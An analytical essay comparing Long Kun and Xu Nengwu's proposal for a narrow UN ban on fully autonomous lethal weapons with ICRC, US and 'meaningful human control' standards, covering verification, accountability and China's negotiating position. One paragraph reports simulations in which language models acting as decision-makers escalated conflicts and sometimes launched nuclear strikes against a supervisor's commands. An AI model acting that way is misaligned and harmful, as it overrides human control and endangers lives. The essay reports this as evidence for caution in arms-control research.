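# Long Kun's proposals for arms control of military AI, compared with Western proposals

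## Long Kun and the UN debate on autonomous weapons

Long Kun (龙坤) is a Chinese security scholar who has written on military artificial intelligence (AI) and arms control. In 2019 and 2020, he and Xu Nengwu wrote two papers on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without human intervention, although states dispute the exact definition. The 2019 paper is a survey of the UN talks on these weapons. In the 2020 paper, Long and Xu proposed a UN ban on only fully autonomous lethal weapons, with checks on compliance, and advised China to keep developing military AI in case the talks failed.

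Both papers came out before 2023, when the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began that year too, and the two initiatives have widened the discussion. Long and Xu were writing about a narrower debate, which states held almost entirely in Geneva. Much of it was about whether to ban these weapons at all.

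### Career and publications

The public record of Long's career covers only a few years. *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will change future war"), a 2019 book review by Zhu Qichao and Long, discusses *Army of None* by Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. The contributor note lists Long as a master's student at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha, and an intern researcher at the university's think tank on defence technology strategy. Zhu headed the university's institute for national security and military strategy.

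By 2020 Long was a doctoral student and still an intern at a think tank. He wrote that year's paper as part of a project of China's Office for International Military Cooperation, which manages the armed forces' foreign relations.

Long also helped translate Scharre's book into Chinese, so he knew the American argument in detail. The reviewers saw the book's central question as whether people should let machines make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. Their review covers Scharre's discussion of the advantages and risks of autonomous weapons, their effect on strategic stability and the law of war, and the reasons arms control had made so little progress. They thought his standpoint was limited but recommended the book as a useful reference.

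There is little public evidence of Long Kun's work after 2020. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) cites a 2021 article by "Li, W. and Long, K." on the opportunities and dangers of AI for military security. The subject fits Long Kun, but the surname and initial are not enough to confirm that he wrote it. He was not a co-author of *军用人工智能国际安全治理亟待加强* ("International security governance of military AI urgently needs strengthening"), a newspaper article on the prospects for a treaty by two members of the same think tank (Zhu and Wang, 2023). Public sources do not show whether he finished his doctorate, what post he holds now or whether he still works on arms control.

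### How the UN talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular conventional weapons. The treaty itself contains general rules, and separate protocols each cover one kind of weapon or hazard, such as landmines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. States choose which protocols to accept, so a new protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it.

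Autonomous weapons came onto the agenda in 2014. Two years later the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where states discuss the subject. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, reports that the group held its second formal session of the year in September 2025.

The GGE decides by consensus, so any state, including one with a stake in the technology, can block a draft that all the others accept. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describe this as one of the most prominent complaints about the group, and contrast it with the UN General Assembly, which can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority. Another complaint is that the CCW has 127 parties, while the General Assembly has 193 member states. The CCW is also an instrument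 of international humanitarian law, which includes duties to spare civilians and avoid excessive incidental harm in armed conflict. Some states want more time for matters outside that law, such as the danger that autonomous weapons could accidentally escalate a crisis.

There is still a case for the consensus rule. An agreement without the large military powers would achieve little, and SIPRI counts the GGE among the few remaining places where those powers still discuss arms control. Many states may even see the rule as an advantage. The veto could stop a proposal like Long and Xu's from becoming a protocol, but it is also part of the reason China, Russia and the United States continue to take part in the talks.

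### The survey of 2019

Xu and Long sorted the agreements and disputes in the talks under technology, ethics, law and military affairs. That same year, states set out what they could agree on in eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

States also disagreed on more basic questions, including what technology they were discussing. Zhu Rongsheng, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023), in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* ("The coalition politics of 'human control' in the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons"), found that the parties had come to understand the issue better over the years but still differed widely on how to define the weapons, and on how, and how far, people must control the use of force. They identified two main camps, one of developed countries around the United States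 and one of developing countries around a coalition of thirteen states.

Governments gave ethical, legal and military reasons for wanting a ban, several of which appear in *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, published in the Indian journal Seminar. Zimbabwe and Chile found it unacceptable to delegate life-and-death decisions to a machine. Mexico argued that a fully autonomous system cannot, by definition, meet the standards of accountability in the Geneva Conventions. Pakistan, which in 2013 became the first country to call for a ban, worried mainly that countries without the technology would suffer most from it, and Morocco feared an arms race. According to Zhu and Wang, the United States argued instead that military AI has clear humanitarian benefits.

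These governments asked for the same thing for different reasons, and different treaties would address those reasons. A rule that kept anyone from having the weapons would meet Pakistan's concern. Wider access to the technology would also meet it, at least partly, but would not address the concerns of Zimbabwe or Chile.

From this, Xu and Long expected states to agree on a working definition of autonomous weapons, designers to build ethics into the weapons, governments to put new weapons through legal review, and the talks to produce a declaration or legal instrument suspending deployment.

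The forecast of a working definition has proved fairly accurate. The GGE has adopted no formal definition, but SIPRI reports that the group has reached an informal "working characterization", which covers weapons that, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Legal review was the safest prediction, since Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. But each state carries out its own review and need not publish the result, so a rival would not learn much from more reviews alone.

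The proposal to build ethics into the weapon itself is harder to assess. According to Zhu and Wang, China promoted "ethics first" as one of its principles in its position papers of 2021 and 2022. But that is a principle for governing AI, and it is much looser than a rule that a weapon applies to its own targets.

The forecast of a suspension has proved the least accurate. The African Group had asked for more than that, a moratorium on developing and manufacturing all autonomous weapons until a complete ban was in place. Years later, the GGE's mandate, which ran to 2026, was still only to formulate elements of an instrument whose legal nature was undecided. The United States did launch a declaration in 2023, but it did so outside the CCW, and the declaration did not include a suspension.

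### Definition, political will and military value

In their 2020 paper, Long and Xu attributed the slow progress toward a treaty to confusion over definitions, the major powers' lack of political will, the temptation of military advantage, and the difficulty of verifying that parties comply. The verification problem shaped their own proposal.

The problem of defining autonomous weapons is clearest when the British definition is compared with that of Peter Asaro and Mark Gubrud, two academic critics of these weapons. Under British military doctrine, a system was autonomous only if it could understand a commander's higher-level intent and choose its own course of action from several alternatives, without depending on human oversight. Asaro and Gubrud use a much broader definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can release lethal force without a human operating it, making the decision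 or confirming it.

A drone that circles over an area and dives on any radar that switches on is autonomous by Asaro and Gubrud's test, because nobody confirms the target, but only automated by the British test, because it does not understand what its commander wants. In 2020, a ban based on the British test would have required armies to give up almost nothing, since no machine in service met it, whereas a ban based on Asaro and Gubrud's would have covered weapons they already had. Arguments over wording in Geneva are therefore often about which weapons each state would give up, and a state that wants no treaty can easily prolong them. SIPRI warns that bringing in other technologies, such as AI that helps commanders choose targets, could send the group's work on a definition back to the beginning.

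There was little political will for a ban among the major military powers. By October 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, listed 30 countries that had called for a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons, a small minority of UN members. The list included China but not the United States or Russia. China's support was limited. In April 2018 its delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and stressed that the ban would cover only their use. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) points out that the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day.

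Three years after Long and Xu, Zhu and Wang, from the same university, still put disagreement about the weapons first among the obstacles to a treaty, and they also listed great-power rivalry and American restrictions on technology. They accused Russia and the United States of obstructing arms control and counted China among the states that promote governance. That division of blame is hard to accept in full, given the drone contest. Kania (2020), an American specialist on the Chinese military, wrote that militaries in general would reject any serious constraints on development because the technology might one day give them an advantage.

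That advantage looked especially large from Beijing. In its July 2019 defence white paper, which Kania quotes, China warned of "technology surprise" and a widening generation gap in military technology. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University had expressed the fear more sharply in 2016, in an article that Zeng translates in part. Hu argued that a country late to mechanised warfare can catch up by buying newer equipment, and one late to information warfare can catch up gradually, but one that falls behind in AI may never recover because a war may not leave it time. Anyone who believes this will see a treaty as a risk unless rivals are certain to keep it.

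The temptation has grown since. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, reports that armies have already used AI-enabled drones with significant autonomous functions in recent conflicts.

### How far such writing reflects official policy

Foreign analysts read Chinese journal articles closely because official texts leave large gaps. According to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Chinese military has published no guidance on its concepts for "intelligentized" warfare, its term for war in which AI is central. Chinese strategists and defence academics have produced thousands of commentaries, reports and papers on the subject. These partly fill the gap, but without official guidance readers cannot tell which of them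 the leadership agrees with.

Zeng made the most systematic attempt to read this literature. He collected every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. The 140 articles dated from 1988 to 2022 and totaled more than 800,000 Chinese characters. He reviewed each one and counted words with software. Most authors worked at military institutes, universities and companies.

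The articles overwhelmingly urged China to move fast on military AI. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were a rare exception, warning in 2022 that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Ninety of the 140 articles mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined. The authors treated it as both a rival and a model, and wrote mostly about narrowing its lead. Interest rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the United States announced a strategy to keep its military edge through new technology and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go.

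All the articles Zeng counted were open publications, and he says they offer insight into the military's official stance but do not represent it. He also concedes that people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. Long and Xu's two papers fall outside his sample because their titles refer to autonomous weapon systems and lack the pair of words he searched for. His count is still good evidence of the climate of opinion in which they wrote, and it explains why their advice to keep developing military AI would have surprised few of their colleagues. However, it is weak evidence of what Chinese arms control specialists thought of a treaty.

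Long and Xu called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons two years after the Chinese delegation had asked for a protocol on the same class of weapon. The link to the Office for International Military Cooperation suggests that someone in the military wanted work of this kind, but it does not show that anyone there approved the conclusions. A paper by a doctoral student and his co-author also does not commit the government to anything.

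## Long and Xu's proposal for a limited ban under the UN

Before proposing a ban, Long and Xu had to say what makes a weapon autonomous. They adopted a scheme from Scharre's *Army of None*, which separates three dimensions of autonomy:

- the task the machine performs on its own, such as steering a missile or choosing its target;
- the role people keep while it works, which may be to approve each attack, to watch and step in if necessary, or nothing at all;
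- the sophistication of the machine's decisions, from a tripwire to software that weighs many inputs.

A weapon can rank high on one dimension and low on another. A landmine is very simple, but nobody supervises it once it is laid. An air-defence system may run complex software while an operator stands ready to switch it off. This explains some of the confusion over definitions in Geneva. The British test was mostly about sophistication, while Asaro and Gubrud asked what role people still played.

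Long and Xu's ban depends mainly on the role people keep. At a minimum, they require that some human judgement remain in the use of lethal force. This is a fairly low minimum, since an operator who only watches a weapon and can call it off might satisfy it.

### Tests from humanitarian law

Long and Xu took their legal tests from international humanitarian law. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, such as checking what the target is, and must not attack anyone who is surrendering. The test of public conscience comes from the Martens clause, which has been part of the law of war since 1899 and protects people even where no treaty has a specific rule.

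Some of these tests are harder for a machine than others. A sensor can often identify a radar by its signal, but recognising surrender means interpreting a gesture in context. Proportionality has no agreed formula that a programmer could use. The duty to take precautions affects design most directly, because commanders must cancel an attack if they learn that the target is not military, and they cannot do so if the weapon cannot be stopped. An artillery shell cannot be stopped either, but it lands within a minute or so, while a drone may search for targets for hours.

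Long and Xu suggested banning autonomous weapons aimed at people while allowing more autonomy in weapons aimed at objects. This fits the tests well, since a radar station, for example, cannot surrender and rarely belongs to civilians. But people are often inside or next to military objects, so a weapon aimed at a truck still has to meet the test of proportionality.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether such a rule would last. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which Scharre co-wrote, reviews past attempts to limit weapons and finds that complete bans mostly did better than rules that allowed a weapon against some targets and not others. States tried to restrict submarine attacks and the bombing of cities with rules of the second kind, but attacked the prohibited targets in wartime. The 1997 landmine treaty is a more encouraging precedent, because it bans mines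 that a person sets off but does not ban anti-vehicle mines. However, those two kinds of mine are physically different, while the same drone could hunt vehicles or people, and only its software would show which.

### Four mechanisms and two further ideas

The proposal has four mechanisms: better weapons reviews, a new CCW protocol, a ban that covers only fully autonomous lethal weapons, and binding verification.

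In their least demanding proposal, Long and Xu wanted states to be more open about how they review new weapons and to exchange experience. This is the closest the paper comes to confidence-building measures, which lower mistrust without limiting weapons, but it proposes no programme under that name. Three years later, Zhu and Wang urged China, the United States and Russia to explore such measures.

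In proposing a protocol, Long and Xu took up an idea that their government had already supported. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, reports that in December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, similar to the CCW protocol on blinding lasers. The country's position paper of April 2018 left this out and asked only for full consideration of how general legal norms apply. Days later the Chinese delegation called for a ban, which partly revived the earlier position.

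The laser protocol is also a good model for a limited ban. CNAS attributes the protocol's success partly to its narrow scope, since armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Long and Xu's ban would similarly let armies keep remotely controlled and supervised weapons. However, states would be giving up more than they did under the laser protocol. A dazzling laser is a much closer substitute for a blinding one than a remotely controlled drone is for an autonomous one, which needs no contact with its operator and so keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link.

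They would also have to agree unanimously. In *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese, Russian and American practices and concluded that the differences make consensus in the CCW hard to reach. In a November 2025 working paper, China still called the convention's role "irreplaceable" and described it as a crucial platform for discussing these weapons.

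Binding verification would be new to the CCW, which has no formal system for checking compliance. The UN centre for AI that Long and Xu proposed would be a natural choice to run one, because diplomats who meet for a few weeks a year cannot examine weapons software. The chemical weapons treaty already has a permanent body of inspectors. But a centre could inspect only what states agreed to show it, so it would not solve the verification problem by itself.

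They also suggested starting with autonomous nuclear weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and CNAS finds that arms control is easier when fewer countries have to agree. The potential harm is also much greater. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that researchers studying AI in the nuclear domain worry about miscalculation by machines, accidents, the speed of war and the loss of opportunities for people to stop an escalation.

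Some experimental evidence supports these worries. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe simulations in which language models acted as military or foreign policy decision-makers. All five models in a 2024 experiment showed some escalation, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 experiment with twelve newer models found cases of models launching nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. These simulations used general-purpose models, most of them now outdated, so the results are better grounds for caution than for predicting how AI would behave in charge of real weapons.

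Western proposals have since moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) combines a ban on offensive AI capacities with voluntary national measures and a high-level political declaration. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The nuclear powers may find this rule the easiest to accept, but starting with it has two drawbacks. First, the CCW deals with conventional weapons, so the nuclear powers would need another forum. Second, they would have great trouble checking compliance. Satellites might detect an uncrewed nuclear-armed submarine, but, as CNAS points out, a rival probably could not observe what AI does inside a nuclear command system.

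### Why inspection is so difficult

Long and Xu recognised that ordinary inspection would not work well for AI. Software is easy to copy, so a state could delete a banned program in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Civilian and military systems also share much of their software, and a state could hide a military function in a civilian product.

AI is harder to inspect than nuclear missiles, even missiles that look alike. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had to distinguish the Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the two looked identical from the outside, but experts developed a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable test exists for AI. Researchers are studying how neural networks work internally, but their methods do not yet produce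 evidence that experts would generally consider conclusive.

The 2022 CNAS study described the problem similarly and discussed four possible solutions, none of which suits Long and Xu's ban very well.

States could let inspectors examine weapons and their software directly. Inspections might reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and a state could install different software as soon as the inspectors left. Continuous monitoring would in principle detect the change, but it could also raise false alarms. If an army improved its software just before a conflict, its rivals might conclude from the alert that it had broken the treaty.

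A limit on features that are visible from outside would be easier to check. States worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all armed small drones, whether autonomous or remotely piloted. The Cold War treaties did something similar when they banned whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads. But a ban on all armed small drones would defeat the purpose of a limited ban, since armies would lose the remotely piloted drones that Long and Xu meant to let them keep.

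States could instead regulate behaviour, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels. Such rules are useful for avoiding collisions and misunderstandings at sea, but less useful for a ban on weapons without human intervention, because an attack that an officer approved can look exactly like one that nobody approved.

The remaining option is to control the chips and large computing facilities on which AI depends. This can work against a single company, as the United States showed in 2020 when it cut Huawei off from advanced chips. But software that recognises vehicles or people can run on a small drone, so limits on large facilities could easily fail to cover it. Zhu and Wang describe American restrictions on chips as an obstacle to cooperation, so China would probably object as well.

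The problem has not become much easier since 2020. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and see confidence-building measures as a more immediate step. They note that AI advances faster than treaties are negotiated, so a treaty might cover technology that armies had already replaced.

### From inspection to accountability

Long and Xu's remedy was to rely less on inspecting technology and more on investigating unlawful killings. Investigators would assign blame along the chain of command, from the people who carried out an attack to those who ordered it.

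Investigators can often work from wreckage, witnesses, orders and the identities of the dead without seeing any secret software. A state could not avoid them by hiding a program in a civilian product, because they would start from what happened on the battlefield. Commanders who expected to answer for a machine's mistakes would also have a reason to test it properly and use it cautiously.

Doing without inspectors has some historical support. The bans on expanding bullets and poison gas had no formal verification system when states adopted them, yet CNAS counts both among the more successful agreements. It argues that states need some way to see whether others comply, but that this need not be official inspection. Gas and expanding bullets leave recognisable injuries, whereas an autonomous drone causes the same injuries as a piloted one.

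The larger problem is that the protocol would ban a type of weapon, while investigators would look for unlawful killings. If an army secretly used fully autonomous drones and hit only enemy soldiers who were lawful targets, it would have broken the ban, but there would be no unlawful killing to investigate. If an army unlawfully killed civilians with remotely controlled drones, an investigation would not show whether it had kept the ban. Accountability would therefore enforce the existing law of war much better than it would enforce the new protocol.

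Blame is also difficult to assign. Commanders are generally responsible for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. That rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one. If a weapon passed its tests and then attacked a wedding after misidentifying it as a military convoy, the commander and the programmers might each reasonably say that nobody could have foreseen it. States could solve this problem by making whoever orders the use of an autonomous weapon responsible for the result, even if that person was not at fault. Commanders might then refuse to use such weapons, an outcome acceptable to supporters of a ban but not to armies.

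The investigation would need to be independent. China, Russia and the United States do not belong to the International Criminal Court, and each would be reluctant to give a UN body the logs of what its weapons did and who approved it. Without the logs, investigators might establish that a killing was unlawful but not whether a machine chose the victim. An investigation also cannot save the people already killed, and it would probably come too late to reassure a rival during a war.

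Some recent Western work applies accountability earlier. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, argues that trust in military AI should rest on clear claims, evidence and accountability throughout a system's life. The brief applies this to relations between states as well as to individual systems and organisations. Investigators could also use the records that developers kept for this purpose. Long and Xu's remedy would be more convincing if it included a similar requirement, for example that every autonomous weapon keep a tamper-resistant record of who authorised each attack, though states would still have to hand the records over.

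### The advice to China

Long and Xu advised China to define LAWS as weapons that are lethal, free of human intervention and impossible to stop. The definition comes from the government's position paper of April 2018, which, as quoted in Lawfare, described autonomy as "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process" of a task. Under that paper's definition, a weapon also had to kill indiscriminately and evolve by learning in ways that people did not expect.

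China kept all five conditions in 2022, and the Lieber Institute reads them as cumulative, meaning that a weapon must meet all five to be prohibited. Long and Xu set only three conditions, so their ban would cover somewhat more weapons than China's. For example, it would cover an unstoppable weapon that can tell soldiers from civilians and does not learn, while China's would not. Critics consider both versions too narrow.

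China has good reason to care about the definition, because a narrow one lets a government support a ban and keep most of its weapons programmes. In its 2022 working paper, China called the definition the key to negotiating any practical control measures and asked states to balance legitimate defence needs against humanitarian concerns.

Long and Xu also wanted China to make sure a treaty did not restrict civilian AI research. This has remained official policy. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which China submitted to the UN, calls for dialogue on regulating military AI, and the Chinese text adds that steps against proliferation should not hinder innovation or peaceful use. The position is reasonable, since image-recognition methods with military uses also help doctors read scans. But it makes verification harder, because a state could most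 easily hide military work in the civilian research that the treaty protects.

Finally, Long and Xu advised China to keep building military AI because the United States might reject a treaty, or join and later leave. This was a realistic concern in 2020, as the United States had left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles the year before and opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. If China stopped its own work and the talks then failed, it could fall further behind. Hu Xiaofeng, whom Zeng quotes, had warned that a country in that position might never catch up.

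The hedge does not contradict the proposal outright, because most military AI has nothing to do with fully autonomous weapons and no state is bound by a treaty that does not yet exist. The hedge could even help an agreement last. CNAS argues that fear of retaliation restrains states in war more than law does, citing Germany, which in the Second World War never used poison gas against powers that could retaliate with it. By that argument, a China able to build autonomous weapons quickly would give the United States a reason to comply with the agreement.

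A treaty banning only the use of autonomous weapons, which China's delegation had asked for in 2018, would still allow research on autonomous targeting as insurance against an American withdrawal. Investigating killings might be a way to enforce such a ban. If the treaty banned development, that research could itself be a violation.

Even under a ban on use, American planners can make the same argument for hedging against China, and neither side can easily tell whether the other's research is insurance or preparation to break the treaty. Each side's programme then justifies the other's, and the lack of good verification makes this worse. Long and Xu's advice is sensible for one country acting alone, but if every major power follows it, they may all enter a ban on use ready to abandon it.

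Chinese scholars were still giving similar advice five years later. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of US AI-enabled armaments on China-US strategic stability"), Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) urged China to improve its AI-enabled combat capability while promoting global rules for AI armaments. They also wanted China and the United States to look for common interests in the field.

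## Meaningful human control and the dispute over what to ban

Long and Xu's minimum requirement is that some human judgement remain in the use of lethal force. This is a weak version of a demand campaigners had been making since 2013, when Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

Article 36 argued that a person who presses a button whenever a computer recommends it does not really control the attack. In its view, before the launch, whoever orders the attack must know how the weapon behaves, what its sensors will treat as a target, and whether civilians are likely to be nearby, and must limit where the weapon may search and for how long. Once the weapon is in flight, somebody needs enough information to notice that the situation has changed and enough time to stop the attack. Someone must also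 be accountable for the result.

The idea of meaningful human control helped the talks in Geneva. Zhu Rongsheng, Qiao-Franco and Su, who conducted 21 interviews with delegates and sat in on six GGE meetings, found that the group had been stuck in circular arguments about what "autonomous" and "automated" mean. Human control gave diplomats something more practical to discuss, and the phrase was vague enough for states with different positions to use.

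The term "meaningful human control" is still vague, especially about time. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer checking them alone would have 3.6 seconds for each, while a staff of fifty sharing the work would have three minutes. A person might formally approve every strike in both cases, but few supporters of meaningful human control would accept 3.6 seconds as enough.

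Support for meaningful human control extends well beyond the West. The coalition of thirteen developing states, which includes Argentina, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and the Philippines, wants binding rules that make autonomous weapons predictable, reliable and explainable enough for people to control. The delegation of Palestine, another member, warned that developed countries would build these weapons and then test and use them elsewhere. Chinese delegates also say that the weapons must stay under human control, although they mean something looser by it.

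### The American standard

The United States prefers the term "human judgment". Under Defense Department Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons must leave room for their commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the revised version was still in force in early 2026.

The directive mainly requires realistic testing and, for most new autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that approval in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, and it does not ban any type of weapon.

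In 2018 the United States told the GGE that no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation. It also objected to the word "control", because an operator may control every function of a weapon and still approve its suggestions by reflex, without judgement. This is a reasonable point, and close to Article 36's own objection to operators who merely press a button. But a standard of "appropriate" judgement leaves each government to decide how much is enough, so other states could hardly show that a government had broken it.

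American officials also argue that autonomy can spare civilians. Their 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits described munitions that destroy or disable themselves if they miss their target, software that helps commanders notice civilians, and automated aiming that improves accuracy. It added that a robot can hold its fire when soldiers would have to shoot to protect themselves. The Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot systems already help crews intercept incoming missiles and shells.

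Some of these benefits are real, but most do not depend on letting a machine choose whom to attack. A munition can disable itself, and software can warn of civilians, while a person still picks the target. The case for full autonomy is strongest in defence against missiles, where people react too slowly and the target is rarely a person. Greater accuracy does not guarantee fewer deaths, because an army that can find targets faster may attack more of them.

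The gap between the two vocabularies has narrowed. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues report that the United States and its allies gradually accepted the term "human control" under pressure from campaigners and developing countries. In March 2022 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed a list of good practices, including human supervision from development to use and proper operator training. The list was voluntary, whereas the thirteen states wanted a treaty.

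### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches it on or launches it, the weapon attacks when its sensors match something nearby to a general target profile. The user therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The definition is broad enough to cover some air-defence systems that have been in service for decades.

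In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban two groups of the weapons it defines as autonomous: those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all others it proposed limits on the kind of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the situations in which armies may use them, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. Operators would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

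The call has since become more urgent. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric asked in August 2026 for a legally binding instrument. UN human rights chief Volker Türk has called for almost the same two bans, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

Long and Xu praised the ICRC's definition in 2020, before the ICRC had made these recommendations, but advised China to use a much narrower one. They could consistently think the ICRC's definition more accurate and the narrower one more useful in a negotiation. But their advice to China matters more than their praise, because the definition in a treaty determines which weapons the treaty covers.

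### A loitering munition under four standards

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose an army launches one to search a valley for two hours. The drone selects a target and dives without human approval, but an operator watching its video can call it back until the last few seconds.

The drone meets the first of Long and Xu's three conditions because it is lethal. It may also meet the second, operating without human intervention, if the operator never steps in. It does not meet the third, being impossible to stop, so their ban would not cover it.

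The ICRC considers the drone an autonomous weapon because its software selects the target and starts the attack, even though the operator can recall it. The ICRC would restrict the drone if it targets radars and ban it if it targets people.

Supporters of meaningful human control would ask whether the operator can make a real decision to let the attack continue. An operator who understands the drone, knows the valley and watches one screen probably could, but not one who watches forty screens. Stricter supporters would reject the drone in either case, because nobody approved the specific attack.

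The American directive classes the drone as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks are exempt from senior review, but this drone searches for targets, so senior officials would have to review it. They could then approve it for use against radars or people.

| Standard | Is the drone an autonomous weapon? | Could an army use it? |
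|---|---|---|
| Long and Xu's definition | No, because the operator can stop it | Yes |
| ICRC | Yes, because it selects and attacks its own target | Against radars, within limits; never against people |
| Meaningful human control | The label matters less than what the operator can do | Only if the operator's control is real |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, with operator supervision | Yes, after senior review |

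If the drone targeted soldiers instead of radars, the ICRC's answer would change but Long and Xu's would not. Jamming mainly affects Long and Xu's answer. If the enemy cuts the radio link and the drone keeps searching for targets, nobody can stop it any more, so a weapon that was legal at launch might fall under Long and Xu's ban in mid-flight. A protocol based on their definition would need to specify whether "impossible to stop" describes a weapon's design or its condition at the moment of attack. It could also require drones to return or disable themselves when they lose contact, though armies want autonomy partly so that drones can keep fighting without it.

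### Would the narrow ban cover anything?

The obvious objection to Long and Xu's definition is that it covers almost no weapons. Commanders rarely want a weapon they cannot stop, since it might attack their own troops or keep attacking after a ceasefire. A government could also exempt nearly any weapon from the ban by adding a recall button, even if the operator had no realistic chance to use it.

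Long and Xu reply that a wider ban would cover precision weapons that armies already have, and would therefore fail. They have a point about the politics, because the United States will not give up Patriot or Aegis, and a treaty that required it to would not get through a body that decides by consensus.

Long and Xu's reply is a valid objection to banning every weapon the ICRC defines as autonomous, but the ICRC does not propose that. The two bans it does propose would leave most air-defence systems in service, subject to limits. Many precision weapons fall outside its definition because a person chooses the target and the weapon only steers itself there. States can combine a broad definition with narrow bans, and Long and Xu do not show why states should narrow the definition instead.

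Their own paper also points toward the ICRC's approach. The rule they suggested against autonomous weapons aimed at people would protect more people than the definition of LAWS they recommended to China. For example, the rule would prohibit an anti-personnel drone with a recall button, which would not count as a LAWS under the definition.

A narrow ban might still be useful as a first step, since states could agree on it more easily and extend it later. The precedent usually cited is the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues caution against drawing broad conclusions from it, because the laser protocol was very limited. In January 2023, they thought a new protocol on autonomous weapons was possible but doubted that it would contain strict rules on human control.

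### China's position since 2022

In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It wanted to ban only the unacceptable ones, which it defined as weapons that met all five of its conditions. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control, complied with humanitarian law and could be suspended by people at any time.

The loitering munition would be acceptable if it met those tests. China thus uses "human control" for an arrangement in which a person may do no more than watch and intervene. The Lieber Institute post makes the same criticism, and adds that weapons outside the ban could still fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. It also finds that responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon is highly autonomous but formally remains under human control.

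In 2024 China backed a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", which the Lieber Institute takes to mean after states agree on definitions and scope. It repeated the condition at the General Assembly in October 2025. Since definitions are among the longest-running disputes between states, China could use this condition to postpone negotiations for years.

China was more cautious still in the working paper it submitted to the CCW in November 2025. It called for the GGE to make substantive progress as soon as possible, but did not ask for a ban or repeat the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. The omission probably does not mean China had dropped the distinction, since the paper covered the whole convention, including a good deal on mine clearance, and the Lieber Institute found the five conditions unchanged in China's contributions to the GGE that year.

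By November 2026 China seemed somewhat more willing to support a new protocol. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting lists China among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for one. This evidence is second-hand, and the quoted phrase could describe anything from active backing to a lack of objection. It also fits China's older position of supporting a protocol with a narrow definition.

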